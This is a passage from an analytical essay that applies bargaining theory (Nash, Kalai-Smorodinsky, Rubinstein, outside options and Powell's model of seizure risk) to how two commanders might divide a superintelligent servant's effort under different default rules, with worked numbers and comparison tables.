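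Consent is harder to dismiss as a source of bargaining power. The servant could force or manipulate B's citizens into joining A's movement, but it couldn't make them join freely. If A cares about their free support, only they can give it, whatever the default rule is. But B can bargain with that support only as far as the citizens follow B's lead, and they can keep refusing only while the servant leaves them alone or protects them. Their consent also has no value to a movement that only wants galaxies.

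So these holdings can change what an agreement would add, or how much a commander likes the default outcome. They don't let anyone choose that outcome unless the servant still depends on human workers.

The choice of default rule is therefore open. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) deals with a similar problem. It treats the moral theories a person is unsure about as parties bargaining over what the person should do. Because theories don't really negotiate, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose a disagreement point by asking which one gives sensible answers. Several of their candidates also make sense as orders to a servant.

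### The servant idles

Under the simplest default rule, the servant does nothing until its commanders agree. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to comply with its genuine requests to pause, even if Claude disagrees, because this "null action" is rarely harmful. Pausing is much less certain to be harmless when the whole world has come to depend on the servant.

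Idleness gives (0, 0) only if it leaves each commander exactly as badly off as if the other controlled the whole servant. It could easily be worse. Suppose an epidemic is spreading through B's territory. The servant would end it under either commander's orders, since the cure takes almost no effort, but an idle servant would not. If this leaves B worse off by 0.5 than if A controlled the whole servant, the disagreement point is (0, −0.5).

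The Nash solution now maximises x × (√(1 − x) + 0.5). If we write s for B's utility, √(1 − x), the product becomes (1 − s²)(s + 0.5). Its derivative is zero when 3s² + s = 1, which gives s = 0.434 and x = 0.811. A's share of the effort rises from 67% to 81% because B would now lose more if bargaining failed. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A's share rises less, from 62% to 70%, and the utilities are (0.699, 0.549).

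An idle servant also protects nobody. During a deadlock, a commander could send soldiers against people the servant had protected, or build a rival superintelligence, so complete idleness favours whoever has the bigger army or the better laboratory. If the commanders want failure to leave both of them with nothing, they have to give the servant fairly detailed instructions to prevent both.

A kinder rule has the servant protect everyone on Earth and otherwise do nothing. Suppose this takes a quarter of its effort and gives B, who mainly wants a safe territory, a utility of 0.5, while A gets nothing. With (0, 0.5) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives A only 41% of the effort. Few people would object to protecting everyone on Earth, but the rule still leaves A with less than two-thirds of what it would have got from (0, 0).

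### The world continues on its present course

Another default rule is that the servant keeps following its last agreed orders. This is attractive if sudden changes are dangerous, and the commanders do not have to imagine a world without the servant.

This disagreement point favours whichever commander the last orders favoured. In the example from the first section, the servant was spending half its effort on A's projects and leaving the rest idle, so the disagreement point was (0.5, 0). From there, the Nash solution is (0.833, 0.408) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.809, 0.437). The idle half leaves the commanders a lot to bargain over, but both solutions give most of it to A.

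This rule also makes temporary deals risky. If B lets the servant work on A's projects for a month while A and B negotiate, that month's orders become the default for everything afterwards. B would be wise to refuse, even if the month itself did B no harm.

The "present course" can mean the world as it is today or the future it is heading for. If B's territory is slowly turning to desert, B's disagreement utility should include the whole decline. The commanders may agree about today's conditions and still argue about the forecast.

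### The servant splits its effort equally

The servant could let each commander direct half of its effort as they like, provided that neither half interferes with the other. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) starts from a similar division for moral uncertainty. Each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the theories then bargain.

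For A and B, an equal split gives (0.5, 0.707). This point is already on the Pareto frontier, so any change that helps one of them hurts the other, and they have nothing to bargain over. B does better with an equal split than with a coin toss to pick one commander, because B values a guaranteed half of the servant much more than an even chance of the whole.

A split leaves room for a deal if both commanders value some joint project. Suppose the servant could spend all its effort on a chain of stations around nearby stars, which would guard B's territory and serve as launch sites for A's ships. Each commander gives the project a utility of 0.8. Compared with the equal split, A gains 0.3 and B gains 0.093, so the product of their gains is 0.028. Adding a 10% chance that B gets the whole servant instead lowers the product to 0.025, and a 10% chance for A lowers it to 0.004. The Nash solution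 is therefore the joint project. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is roughly the lottery with a 10% chance for B, which gives A a utility of about 0.72 and B about 0.82.

The commanders can also make a deal when the servant splits several kinds of things. If the rule gave each commander half of every galaxy and half of B's own territory, A would gladly trade its half of the territory for more stars. This doesn't come up in the running example because effort is all of one kind.

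### A lottery picks one commander

Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, analysed the case where failure to agree leads to a coin toss and the winner may choose any outcome. The disagreement point is then the average of the two players' favourite outcomes, which is the random-dictator point. For A and B, this is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rule assumes that nobody can rig the toss and that the servant will then obey the winner permanently.

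Soileau adds the restriction that a winner who likes several outcomes equally must choose the one best for the loser. This makes no difference when both commanders want all of the servant's effort. But if A has no use for more than two-thirds of it, A must leave the rest to B after winning, and B gets a utility of 0.577 from it instead of nothing. That raises B's disagreement utility from 0.5 to 0.789. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider the random-dictator point, but they leave open how to define it when someone has more than one favourite.

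Because B is risk averse, both commanders prefer a sure division to the coin toss if it gives A between 50% and 75% of the effort. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, A's utility is about 0.63 and B's is about 0.61.

No player would accept less than the lottery is worth to them, so Soileau instead removes every outcome that gives anyone less, imagines the same lottery over what remains, and repeats. For A and B, the first two lotteries are worth (0.5, 0.5) and (0.625, 0.604), and the sequence converges to about (0.630, 0.608). It isn't obvious why the later, imaginary lotteries should count, since the winner of a real one could still take the whole servant. All three methods give nearly the same answer here, because the lottery leaves so little to gain.

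When the frontier is a straight line, the lottery leaves nothing to gain. If A and B disagree only about whether to turn the Moon into telescopes or computers, the coin toss is already on the frontier. But they can still gain by combining disputes. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two moral theories favor different options in each of two choices. One choice matters much more under the first theory, and the other matters much more under the second. Tossing a coin for each choice scores an average of 0 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. Following each theory on the choice that matters more under it scores 9 under both. So if the default is a lottery, commanders should bargain over everything together.

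### One named commander prevails

A default rule can also set the winner in advance, and the rules for current AI systems do something like this. Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards the operator (the business that builds a product on Claude) when the operator's goals genuinely conflict with the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines which one the model should follow when they conflict.

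If the rule names A, the disagreement point is (1, 0). A already has the whole servant and rejects every offer, so there is no bargain. What B gets depends on the exceptions to the rule. Anthropic makes several exceptions for users, so an operator can't direct Claude to harm them, deceive them in ways that damage their interests, or keep them from help they urgently need. If similar exceptions guaranteed B a twentieth of the servant's effort, B's utility would rise from 0 to 0.22, because B values the first bit of effort the most.

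Ranking commanders doesn't settle a conflict between two of equal rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, summarises OpenAI's rules for instructions at the same level: explicit ones beat implicit ones, and then later ones beat earlier ones. Favouring the later instruction is sensible when one person has changed their mind, but with two equal commanders it means that whoever speaks last prevails. If there is a deadline, both will try to give the final order just before it. If there is none, the servant may keep switching between A's projects and B's and finish few of them.

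### Everyone dies, or the worst possible thing happens

The harshest candidates measure each party's gains relative to a catastrophe. In Kosoy's proposal, the disagreement point is that everyone dies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider an "anti-utopia point", which gives each party the lowest utility it could get from any available option, even if no single option is that bad for everyone.

These candidates leave the most to bargain over, but they don't treat the commanders alike. A counts only settled galaxies and gets none whether everyone is dead or B has the whole servant, so A's disagreement utility is still 0. For B, the death of every citizen is far worse than A's victory. Suppose B gives it a utility of −5. B would then rather let A have the whole servant than try to win it at a more than one-in-six risk of everyone dying. With (0, −5) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution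 gives A 99% of the servant's effort and B a utility of 0.097, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 89% and B a utility of 0.333.

The worst possible outcome also depends on which options are available, including options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is undecided between two moral theories and has applications for cash transfers, a vegan leaflet campaign and the eradication of a disease. A fourth application then arrives for pointless and cruel experiments on rats. Neither theory supports funding it, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the others.

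With these numbers and equal weight on the two theories, the Nash solution measured from the anti-utopia point picks the disease programme when there are only three applications. The fourth, for rat experiments, lowers one theory's worst outcome from 10 to −50, and the solution switches to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by considering only outcomes on the Pareto frontier when they identify each theory's worst. Without that restriction, inventing a new way to make B suffer would shift the division of the servant's effort in A's favour, even if nobody ever used or mentioned it.

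Commanders would be reckless to make a catastrophe the real default, because talks sometimes fail. It makes more sense as a number in a formula that the servant applies without negotiation. But a commander who is free to refuse will compare the formula's result with what would happen after a refusal. If the real default is a lottery, B can expect 0.5 from refusing and won't accept 0.097.

### The default rules compared

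| Default rule | Disagreement point (A, B) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, at no extra cost to either | (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| Idle, with an epidemic in B's territory | (0, −0.5) | (0.811, 0.434) | (0.699, 0.549) |
| Protect everyone, otherwise idle | (0, 0.5) | (0.411, 0.768) | (0.406, 0.771) |
| Last orders: half to A, half idle | (0.5, 0) | (0.833, 0.408) | (0.809, 0.437) |
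| Equal split | (0.5, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.707) |
| Fair lottery | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.631, 0.608) | (0.630, 0.608) |
| A prevails | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Everyone dies | (0, −5) | (0.991, 0.097) | (0.889, 0.333) |

A's utility equals its share of the effort. Changing the default rule alone can move that share from 41% to 100%, while switching between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky moves it by at most about 11 percentage points. The commanders' choice of default rule can therefore matter much more than which solution they judge fairer once that rule is fixed.

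Even default rules that look neutral favour one commander. Under the Nash solution, A ranks idleness without extra losses first, the lottery second and an equal split third, while B ranks them in reverse. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A slightly prefers the lottery to idleness. So a commander needs to know which solution will follow before deciding which default rule to push for.

### Power for whoever is content with the default

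The same problem came up in the comments on *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John 2025), which proposed aligning very capable AI systems to a process that responds to everything each person values. John suggested something like Nash bargaining. A commenter whose team had built a "moral parliament", in which rival worldviews bargain over a budget, replied that the results had been very sensitive to the default. When the default gave each worldview its own share of the budget, each usually preferred its share to any compromise.

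The commenter gave an example with two worldviews. One gives weight to suffering everywhere in proportion to its amount, and the other gives most of its weight to local matters. Relative to the world's present course, option P gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option Q gives them 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so Q is the Nash solution.

If the default is instead the worst possible outcome, the global worldview's gains rise by 10,000 and the local one's by 2, so P gives (10,002, 12) and Q gives (10,004, 8). The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, and the solution switches to P. Both options are worth the same to each worldview as before, but moving from P to Q now raises the global worldview's gain by only 0.02% instead of doubling it. The worldview that rates the catastrophe as worse loses nearly all its influence over everything else, just as B did when the default was that everyone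 dies.

The commenter objected that anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate power. If the default is no future, people who think it would be better if nobody were born have no reason to accept any other plan, and each of them can block everyone else. People who like things as they are get that power if the default is for things to continue unchanged. John agreed that defaults are a problem and expected that someone would have to concede or some principle would have to be compromised.

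This power has a decent defence in ordinary bargaining. A homeowner who loves the house can hold out for a high price, and it seems right that nobody can make the owner sell at a loss. But the owner had the house before the buyer came along. A commander who is content with the default has the advantage only because of how someone wrote the servant's instructions, so the defence works only if there was a good reason to write them that way.

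The commanders could try to choose a default that satisfies nobody, to give everyone a reason to keep talking. Such a default has to lie well inside the frontier, so if the talks fail anyway, the servant wastes much of what it could do for them. In the running example, an equal split wastes nothing, but it leaves no deal that both A and B would prefer.

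## How does the way commanders negotiate turn a disagreement point into a share?

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formulas turn a disagreement point into a division without modeling the negotiation. That is enough if the commanders order the servant to apply a formula. If they haggle instead, the division also depends on who is in a hurry, what the servant does while they talk, and whether either of them can end the talks. These details also determine whether the disagreement point is what the commanders get if the talks go on forever or what they get if the talks collapse, and the two can be very different.

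### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple form of haggling. A proposes a division of the servant's effort. B either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. They can alternate offers indefinitely, and the servant does nothing useful to either of them until someone accepts. Suppose for now that each commander values every extra unit of effort as much as the last, as a movement that wants galaxies would.

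The game has a definite answer only because the players lose something by waiting. Muthoo (2000) points out in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that if they lost nothing by haggling, each side could demand its favourite terms forever. Rubinstein gave each player a *discount factor*, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. A commander who loses 3% of the value by waiting a round has a discount factor of 0.97.

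A might declare that it will refuse anything below 90%. If B believed this, B would settle for 10%. But if B offers A 80% anyway, refusing would make A wait another round, with no reason to expect better terms. B can see that A would accept, so B ignores the declaration. Rubinstein allowed only plans that a player would still want to follow at every stage of the game, which rules out empty threats like this one. Game theorists call a pair of such plans a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

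The division follows from two equations. Let a be A's share when A makes the offer, and b be B's share when B makes it. Write δA and δB for the discount factors. If B refuses A's offer, B can get b one round later, which is worth δB × b today. A therefore offers B exactly that much and keeps the rest:

1 − a = δB × b

By the same reasoning, B offers A what A could get by waiting:

1 − b = δA × a

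Solving the two equations gives A's share when A goes first:

a = (1 − δB) / (1 − δA × δB)

Suppose the commanders take turns making one offer a year, and each year of delay reduces a deal's value by 1% for A and 3% for B. If A goes first, A gets 0.03/0.0397, or 75.6%. If B goes first, A gets 99% of that, or 74.8%. Either way, the other side accepts the first offer, so there is no delay.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof that no other division is possible. Let M be the most A could get as proposer in any equilibrium. B never has to offer A more than δA × M, so B can always get at least 1 − δA × M when it's B's turn. A's own offer must then leave B at least δB times that amount, so M can't exceed the value given by the formula above. The same argument, applied to the least A could get, shows that A never gets less than that value.

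The advantage of going first disappears when offers come quickly. If a round lasts a day instead of a year, one round costs each commander a tiny loss proportional to their yearly discount rate, and the formula approaches

A's share = B's discount rate / (A's rate + B's rate)

With rates of 1% and 3% a year, A gets 3/4 of the effort whoever speaks first.

The result depends on what kind of loss delay causes. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each round, regardless of the deal they are waiting for. Suppose A goes first. If A loses 1% of the servant's effort each round and B loses 2%, A gets everything. If we swap the losses, A gets only 1%. A fixed loss is a good way to model negotiators' salaries. But for a commander, delay mostly means going without the servant's work, so a proportional loss seems more realistic.

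The answer also stops being unique if the commanders can trade only in coarse units. If they could divide effort only in whole percentage points, and each lost less than 1% by waiting a round, any division could be an equilibrium, because each would lose less by refusing an offer than by making the smallest possible concession. The servant's effort should divide finely enough to avoid this, but the problem might arise in a dispute over a few indivisible projects, unless the commanders use lotteries.

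### Patience as a bargaining weight

Patience can give a commander a larger weight in the Nash product. When offers come quickly, Rubinstein's game leads to a weighted Nash solution in which each commander's weight is inversely proportional to their discount rate. If A's discount rate is 1% and B's is 3%, A's weight is 3/4 and B's is 1/4.

In the running example, where B is risk averse, equal patience gives A two-thirds of the effort, as under the ordinary Nash solution. If A's discount rate is 1% and B's is 3%, A gets 86% and B's utility falls to 0.378. Risk aversion and impatience then both reduce B's share.

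A probably has a much lower discount rate than this. A movement that wants to settle galaxies, and doesn't care when, loses almost nothing by starting a year late, while a government whose citizens are ageing and falling ill loses a lot. If A lost only a ten-thousandth of a percent of its utility from a year's delay, it would get more than 99.99% of the effort, and B's utility would be about 0.004.

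I wouldn't take that number literally. It requires B to be certain that A would wait for centuries, and A's leaders presumably want to see some ships launched. But the side with the most distant goals does seem to have a large advantage if the servant idles until the commanders agree.

B can reduce this advantage by making delay less painful. In Muthoo's example, Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal before facing the miners' union. B could store food and medicine before the talks begin.

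Changing the default rule would help B more. Suppose the servant protects everyone during the talks, which gives B a utility of 0.5 and A nothing while they last. With discount rates of 1% for A and 3% for B, A's share falls from 86% to 58%. A patient commander therefore has a selfish reason to oppose even a humane interim rule. Muthoo calls what a party receives during the talks its *inside option*. A better inside option lets a party hold out for more, just as a homeowner who enjoys living in the house can hold out for a better price.

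### Is the disagreement point a delay or a collapse?

People also settle because they fear the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this fear with impatience as a reason to agree. It finds that both lead to a Nash solution when the pressure to settle is slight, but each requires its own disagreement point.

If the parties agree because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what they receive while they are still talking, such as what workers and a firm live on during a strike. If they agree because they fear the talks will collapse, it is what they receive after the collapse.

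The Nash product comes from the following conditions in the second case. Suppose the commanders don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries a 1% risk that the talks end for good. Each commander's gain is the amount by which their payoff exceeds what they would get after a collapse. A's offer must give B 99% of the gain B would get from B's own offer, and B's offer must give A 99% of the gain A would get from A's own.

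Both offers then give the same product of gains, which is 99% of A's gain from A's offer multiplied by B's gain from B's offer. Along the frontier, this product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the two offers lie on opposite sides of the peak. As the risk per refusal shrinks, the offers converge on the peak, which is the Nash solution.

Negotiations between ordinary bargainers usually collapse because of an outside event. Muthoo's examples are a rival firm inventing a better technology and an honest policeman interrupting the negotiation of a bribe. No outside event can take the servant away from A and B, and if their negotiators walk out in anger, the servant will still be there when they return. A final collapse therefore has to come from the default rule itself.

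If the servant idles for as long as the talks last, only impatience gives its commanders a reason to settle. The disagreement point is then the payoff they get while the servant idles, and their weights depend on how patient they are. The servant's instructions might also say that a lottery will pick one commander if the talks fail permanently, but this clause has no effect on the division if nothing ever makes the failure permanent.

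Suppose the servant will hold the lottery at a deadline and then obey the winner forever. If the commanders lose little by delaying until then, the disagreement point is the value of the lottery, (0.5, 0.5).

The commanders then care a great deal about who makes the last offer. A gets 75% of the effort if A makes it, because A needs to leave B only 0.5, but only 50% if B makes it. Both sides foresee this, so the order of offers affects every earlier round. If the deadline is so distant that waiting for it would leave both commanders much worse off, the outcome is close to the one with no deadline.

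The servant can prevent a fight over who makes the last offer by closing the talks at a random moment. If the talks have the same small chance of closing each day, nobody knows which offer will be the last. When the talks are expected to close soon, the outcome is close to the Nash solution from the lottery, which gives A 63%.

For longer waits, impatience and fear of collapse both matter. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for this case. If the yearly rate of closure is λ and a commander's discount rate is r, that commander's disagreement utility is λ/(λ + r) times the payoff after closure, and their weight is proportional to 1/(λ + r). The table applies this formula to a servant that idles until the lottery, with a discount rate of 3% for B.

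| Average wait until the lottery | A's share if A's rate is 1% | A's share if A loses almost nothing by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 81% | 91% |
| 10 years | 69% | 71% |
| 1 year | 64% | 64% |

A random deadline of about ten years would remove most of the advantage A gets from extreme patience, so B should favor a deadline and A should oppose one.

All this holds only if the rule after the deadline is final. If the servant splits its effort equally after the deadline but the commanders can still agree to replace that split, the talks continue, with the equal split as the new payoff during delay.

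### Options that matter only if someone would use them

An *outside option* is an alternative a party can take by leaving the talks. Unlike a random closure, it happens only if somebody chooses it, so it affects the bargain differently.

Muthoo explains the difference with a house sale. Aruna would sell for anything above £50,000, Mohan would pay up to £70,000, and they are equally patient, so they would settle on £60,000. Suppose another buyer offers Aruna a fixed £59,000. Mohan still has no reason to pay more than £60,000, because Aruna would rather take that than leave for £59,000. If we treated the offer as her disagreement point instead, she and Mohan would split the remaining £11,000 and agree on £64,500. If the other buyer offers £62,000, Aruna would leave unless Mohan matched it.

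Under the *outside-option principle*, an outside option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining. The owner then gets the value of the option, and the other party keeps the rest.

A and B are assumed to command the only decisive servant, so neither has an outside option of their own. The default rule could create one, for example by letting either commander call for the lottery at any time.

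The right to trigger the lottery changes nothing if the commanders are equally patient and the servant otherwise idles. A and B already get 0.667 and 0.577 by bargaining, so neither would choose the lottery's 0.5. If the lottery instead arrived at random, and soon enough that delay hardly mattered, it would lower A's share to 63%. The commanders therefore need to specify who can trigger the lottery as well as what it does.

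The right to call the lottery matters more if B is impatient. If A's discount rate is 1% and B's is 3%, B's utility without the right would be only 0.378. With it, B can insist on 0.5, which reduces A's share from 86% to 75%. A right to call for an equal split would be even better for B, because it would give B a utility of 0.707 however impatient B was.

The principle also depends on when a commander can leave. It holds if a commander can leave only after refusing an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to improve its terms. The economist Avner Shaked found that the principle fails if a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That party can present its offer as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. A careful default rule would therefore let a commander call the lottery only in reply to an offer.

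Game theorists don't entirely agree about outside options. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten analysed a somewhat different bargaining model and reached very different conclusions, which Binmore and colleagues call worrying in their survey.

### If one commander could seize the servant

The bargaining changes if a commander might take sole control, for example by storming the data centre or bribing the engineers who maintain the servant's list of commanders. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, added such an option to Rubinstein's game with wars and lawsuits in mind. A player who receives an offer can accept it, make a counter-offer, or try to impose a settlement. Trying to impose a settlement gives the whole prize to one player with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p, and both players lose something in the attempt.

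Powell calls a player *dissatisfied* if an attempt to impose an outcome would be worth more to them than the bargain they would reach if nobody could impose one. At most one player can be dissatisfied when offers come quickly. The two players' chances of winning add up to 1 and both lose something in an attempt, so the values of an attempt add up to less than 1. Their utilities from the bargain add up to at least 1, so an attempt can't be worth more than the bargain to both players.

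Suppose A and B are equally patient and the servant idles, so that A would normally get 0.667. If an attempt to take control has a 60% chance of success and reduces A's payoff by 0.1, it is worth 0.5 to A. That is less than 0.667, so A's ability to make the attempt has no effect. If the chance is 90%, the attempt is worth 0.8, and B has to offer A 80% of the effort, which leaves B with a payoff of 0.447. As long as B knows these numbers, B makes that offer, A accepts it, and no attempt takes place.

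In Powell's main model, each side knows only its own cost. The satisfied player makes one offer, and the dissatisfied player either accepts it or tries to seize the prize. Further haggling would be pointless because, among the types of dissatisfied player who might keep talking, the one with the lowest cost knows that the satisfied player will never offer more than an attempt is worth to that type. That type would rather make the attempt now than get the same value later.

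B must therefore weigh a generous offer against the risk that A will attempt a seizure. Suppose A's chance of success is 90% and, as far as B knows, A's cost of an attempt is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. A failed bargain is worth 0 to B after costs. Offering A 85% would remove the risk and give B a utility of 0.387. B's best offer is 78%, which carries a 13% risk of an attempt but raises B's expected utility to 0.403.

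According to Powell, the risk of war is zero when the expected result of force matches what the two sides would agree on without it. If both sides are risk-neutral, the risk never falls as the gap between those two outcomes grows. He therefore rejects both positions in a long dispute among scholars of international relations, that war is less likely when two states are equally strong and that it is less likely when one is much stronger.

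This suggests two ways for the commanders to avoid a seizure. They could choose a default rule under which each side's bargained share matches its chance of taking control, but this rewards whoever is best placed to attack the data centre. Or they could protect the servant so well that either side would lose more by attempting a seizure than it could hope to gain. The second seems clearly better if they can do it, and it returns them to the original case, where only the servant's instructions matter.

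### How people bargain in experiments

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested whether people ignore an outside option that nobody would take. The conventional method treats the option as the disagreement point, so it predicts that a person who could leave with 30% of the money will get 65%. The outside-option principle predicts that the same person will get about half, as if the option weren't there. The principle predicted the results better than the conventional method did.

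People respond to a real change in the disagreement point much less than theory predicts. If bargainers are risk-neutral, both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predict that an extra £1 in your disagreement payoff raises your share by 50p, and an extra £1 in your opponent's lowers it by 50p.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, drew each player's disagreement payoff at random, between 5% and 45% of the money at stake, and told both players the amounts. In one game, the players each made a single demand at the same time. If the demands added up to more than the money at stake, both players got their disagreement payoffs. An extra £1 in disagreement payoff changed demands by only about 20p. In a second game, players could exchange proposals freely until time ran out, and the effect was about 30p.

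If A and B were risk-neutral and behaved like the players in the second game, raising A's disagreement utility from 0 to 0.3 would move A's share from 50% to about 59%, instead of the 65% that theory predicts.

Players might have ignored these payoffs because the experimenters had assigned them at random. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, therefore had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn them. Each player spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers and earned 15p toward their disagreement payoff for each string completed. Some players got shorter strings, so they usually earned more. Pairs then bargained over £10, either by making one demand each or by exchanging proposals freely for two minutes.

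About a quarter of the time, one player had earned more than £5 and would have lost money from an equal split. In these cases, players who could exchange proposals used their position about as fully as theory predicts. In every other condition, players responded less than theory predicts, and they responded least when they made single demands and neither had earned more than £5. An equal split seems to appeal strongly to people as long as nobody loses money by accepting it.

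Anbarci and Feltovich also describe a 1993 alternating-offers experiment by Kahn and Murnighan, which varied the players' patience, the risk of breakdown and the second player's outside option, among other things. The players' responses were between 48% and 88% of the predicted size, depending on the measure.

Commanders with a superintelligent adviser might respond more fully to the disagreement point than students with two minutes and £10 at stake. If the default rule lets each commander consult the adviser privately, neither will miscalculate or need to guess whether the other has understood the position. Such guessing may partly explain the weak response in games where each player makes a single demand, since the response is stronger when players can exchange proposals.

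But an adviser might not remove the attraction of equal shares. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that standard models of self-interested players can't explain their 2013 results, even with risk aversion, while a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. An obedient adviser helps commanders get what they want, which may include fairness. If it does, their utilities should already reflect that, and the frontier differs from the one in the running example.

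It's also less obvious what an equal split would be. With £10, it's clearly £5 each. A and B could argue for equal effort, which gives A 50%, or for equal utility, which gives A 62%. I expect each would think the version that favours them is fairer, and we can't tell from the laboratory results which version would win.

### Three or more commanders

Rubinstein's equilibrium is no longer unique when there are three commanders. In Shaked's example, three players take turns proposing a division, which takes effect only if the other two accept. If each player's discount factor is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, and the players agree on it immediately.

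The players' expectations sustain such a division. Suppose everyone expects C to get nothing, and C proposes an equal split instead. The others can then expect a new division that gives one of them everything. That player does better to refuse C's offer and wait, so C gains nothing by making it. If we assume that players ignore past offers, there is again only one answer, and it is close to equal shares when the players are patient. Binmore and colleagues doubt this assumption because people do learn from past offers. Three commanders therefore have a stronger reason than two to have the servant apply a formula.

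The effect of the disagreement point also depends on how many commanders must agree. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied groups that risk a breakdown after each failed round. A player with a better disagreement payoff gets more if everyone must consent, but can expect to get less if a majority is enough. Among three commanders, one who would do well if talks collapsed demands a large share for agreeing, so the other two can keep more by making a deal without that commander.

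## Who sets the disagreement point, and can that be settled without another dispute?

If the Nash solution will then be applied to their bargain, A wants the servant to idle until there is a deal, and B wants it to split its effort equally. Suppose A and B negotiate over which of these default rules to use. Each will compare every offer with what the servant would do if these talks failed. The talks therefore have their own disagreement point, which depends on a further default rule that A and B can also dispute.

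Agreeing on a disagreement point is no easier for the commanders than agreeing on their shares of the superintelligence. Both can work out which shares follow from each disagreement point, so arguing about the disagreement point means arguing about the shares. If they had a method of choosing a disagreement point that both accepted, they could use it to set the shares directly.

The regress ends because the servant always does something, even when its commanders have agreed on nothing. Kıbrıs points out that a deal needs everyone's consent, while any party can bring about the disagreement outcome alone by refusing. The last default rule in the chain is therefore the one policy that either commander can impose on the other, and a commander who likes it has no reason to give it up. So by the time the servant is running, whoever wrote its instructions has mostly settled the dispute over the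 default in their own favor.

### The founding bargain

The parties have a better chance of settling the default before they build the superintelligence, while each still has the money, computing power and perhaps the army to act alone. If they fail to agree, they race to build it. That race is the disagreement point for their talks about the default, so no one has to write a rule for what happens if those talks fail.

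Suppose a race would give A a 50% chance of sole command of a superintelligence, B a 30% chance, and a 20% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. The disagreement point is then (0.5, 0.3). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give A about 73% of the effort and B a utility of about 0.52. Both sides do far better than by racing, and they hardly need to argue about which solution to use.

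The founders can make this deal the default rule, so that the servant carries out the agreed division unless both commanders order something else. The disagreement point for later bargaining then lies on the frontier, and neither commander gains by stalling. If the servant discovers something that could help both, they can bargain over that improvement alone.

This is probably the best answer available, but the founders should fix the default before anyone makes a contribution they can't take back. If A delivers its chips in January and the parties don't agree on the default rule until June, A may no longer be able to build alone by then, which would lower its disagreement utility.

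Each party's chance of winning the race also affects the deal, even if the race never happens. If A expands its own laboratory until its chance of winning is 60% and B's is 20%, A's share under the Nash solution rises from 73% to 81%. Each party therefore has a reason to spend money preparing for a race it hopes to avoid.

Some servants may have no founding bargain. If a company builds one and a government later forces the company to share command, the default is whatever the company's engineers wrote. Even where there is a founding bargain, it gives no weight to people who couldn't have raced, which is nearly everyone, so they get only what the founders want for them.

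### Weighting goals by the chance of victory

Some writers on AI conflict would replace the founding negotiation with a forecast. Two rivals estimate each side's chance of winning a war between them, then build one system that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with those chances as the weights. This is one form of what these writers call a "value handshake". It is meant to give each side roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction.

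This doesn't hold for A and B. Suppose A would win a war with a probability of 60%. The joint system maximises 0.6x + 0.4√(1 − x), where x is A's share of the effort. The maximum is at x = 8/9, which gives B a utility of 0.333. If war caused no losses, B would have a 40% chance of getting everything, for an expected utility of 0.4. B would therefore rather fight, unless the losses from war reduced that expected utility to 0.333 or less.

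The same is true whenever A is the favourite. If A's chance of winning is below about 39%, A would instead do better in a costless war. Like Armstrong's Mutual Worth rule, a weighted sum guarantees neither side a minimum payoff. It also depends on the utility scales, so doubling all of B's utilities cuts A's share from 89% to 56%.

The rivals could instead divide the effort in proportion to their chances. A would get 60% and B 40%, for utilities of 0.6 and 0.632. A would do only as well as in a costless war, and B would get the whole benefit of avoiding the gamble. Or they could treat the war as the disagreement point and apply the Nash solution. A would then get 73% and B 27%, for utilities of 0.73 and 0.52, so both would do better than in the war.

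Weighting by each side's chance of victory has other problems that a better formula wouldn't remove. It ignores how much the war would destroy. If fighting would ruin nearly everything, the disagreement point is close to (0, 0) whoever is more likely to win, and A has a 60% chance of winning very little. The weighting also gives both sides a reason to arm before they merge. And it has to use the odds as they stood before the founding, because afterwards the servant's protection would prevent either side from winning a war.

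### Taking the disagreement point from the feasible set

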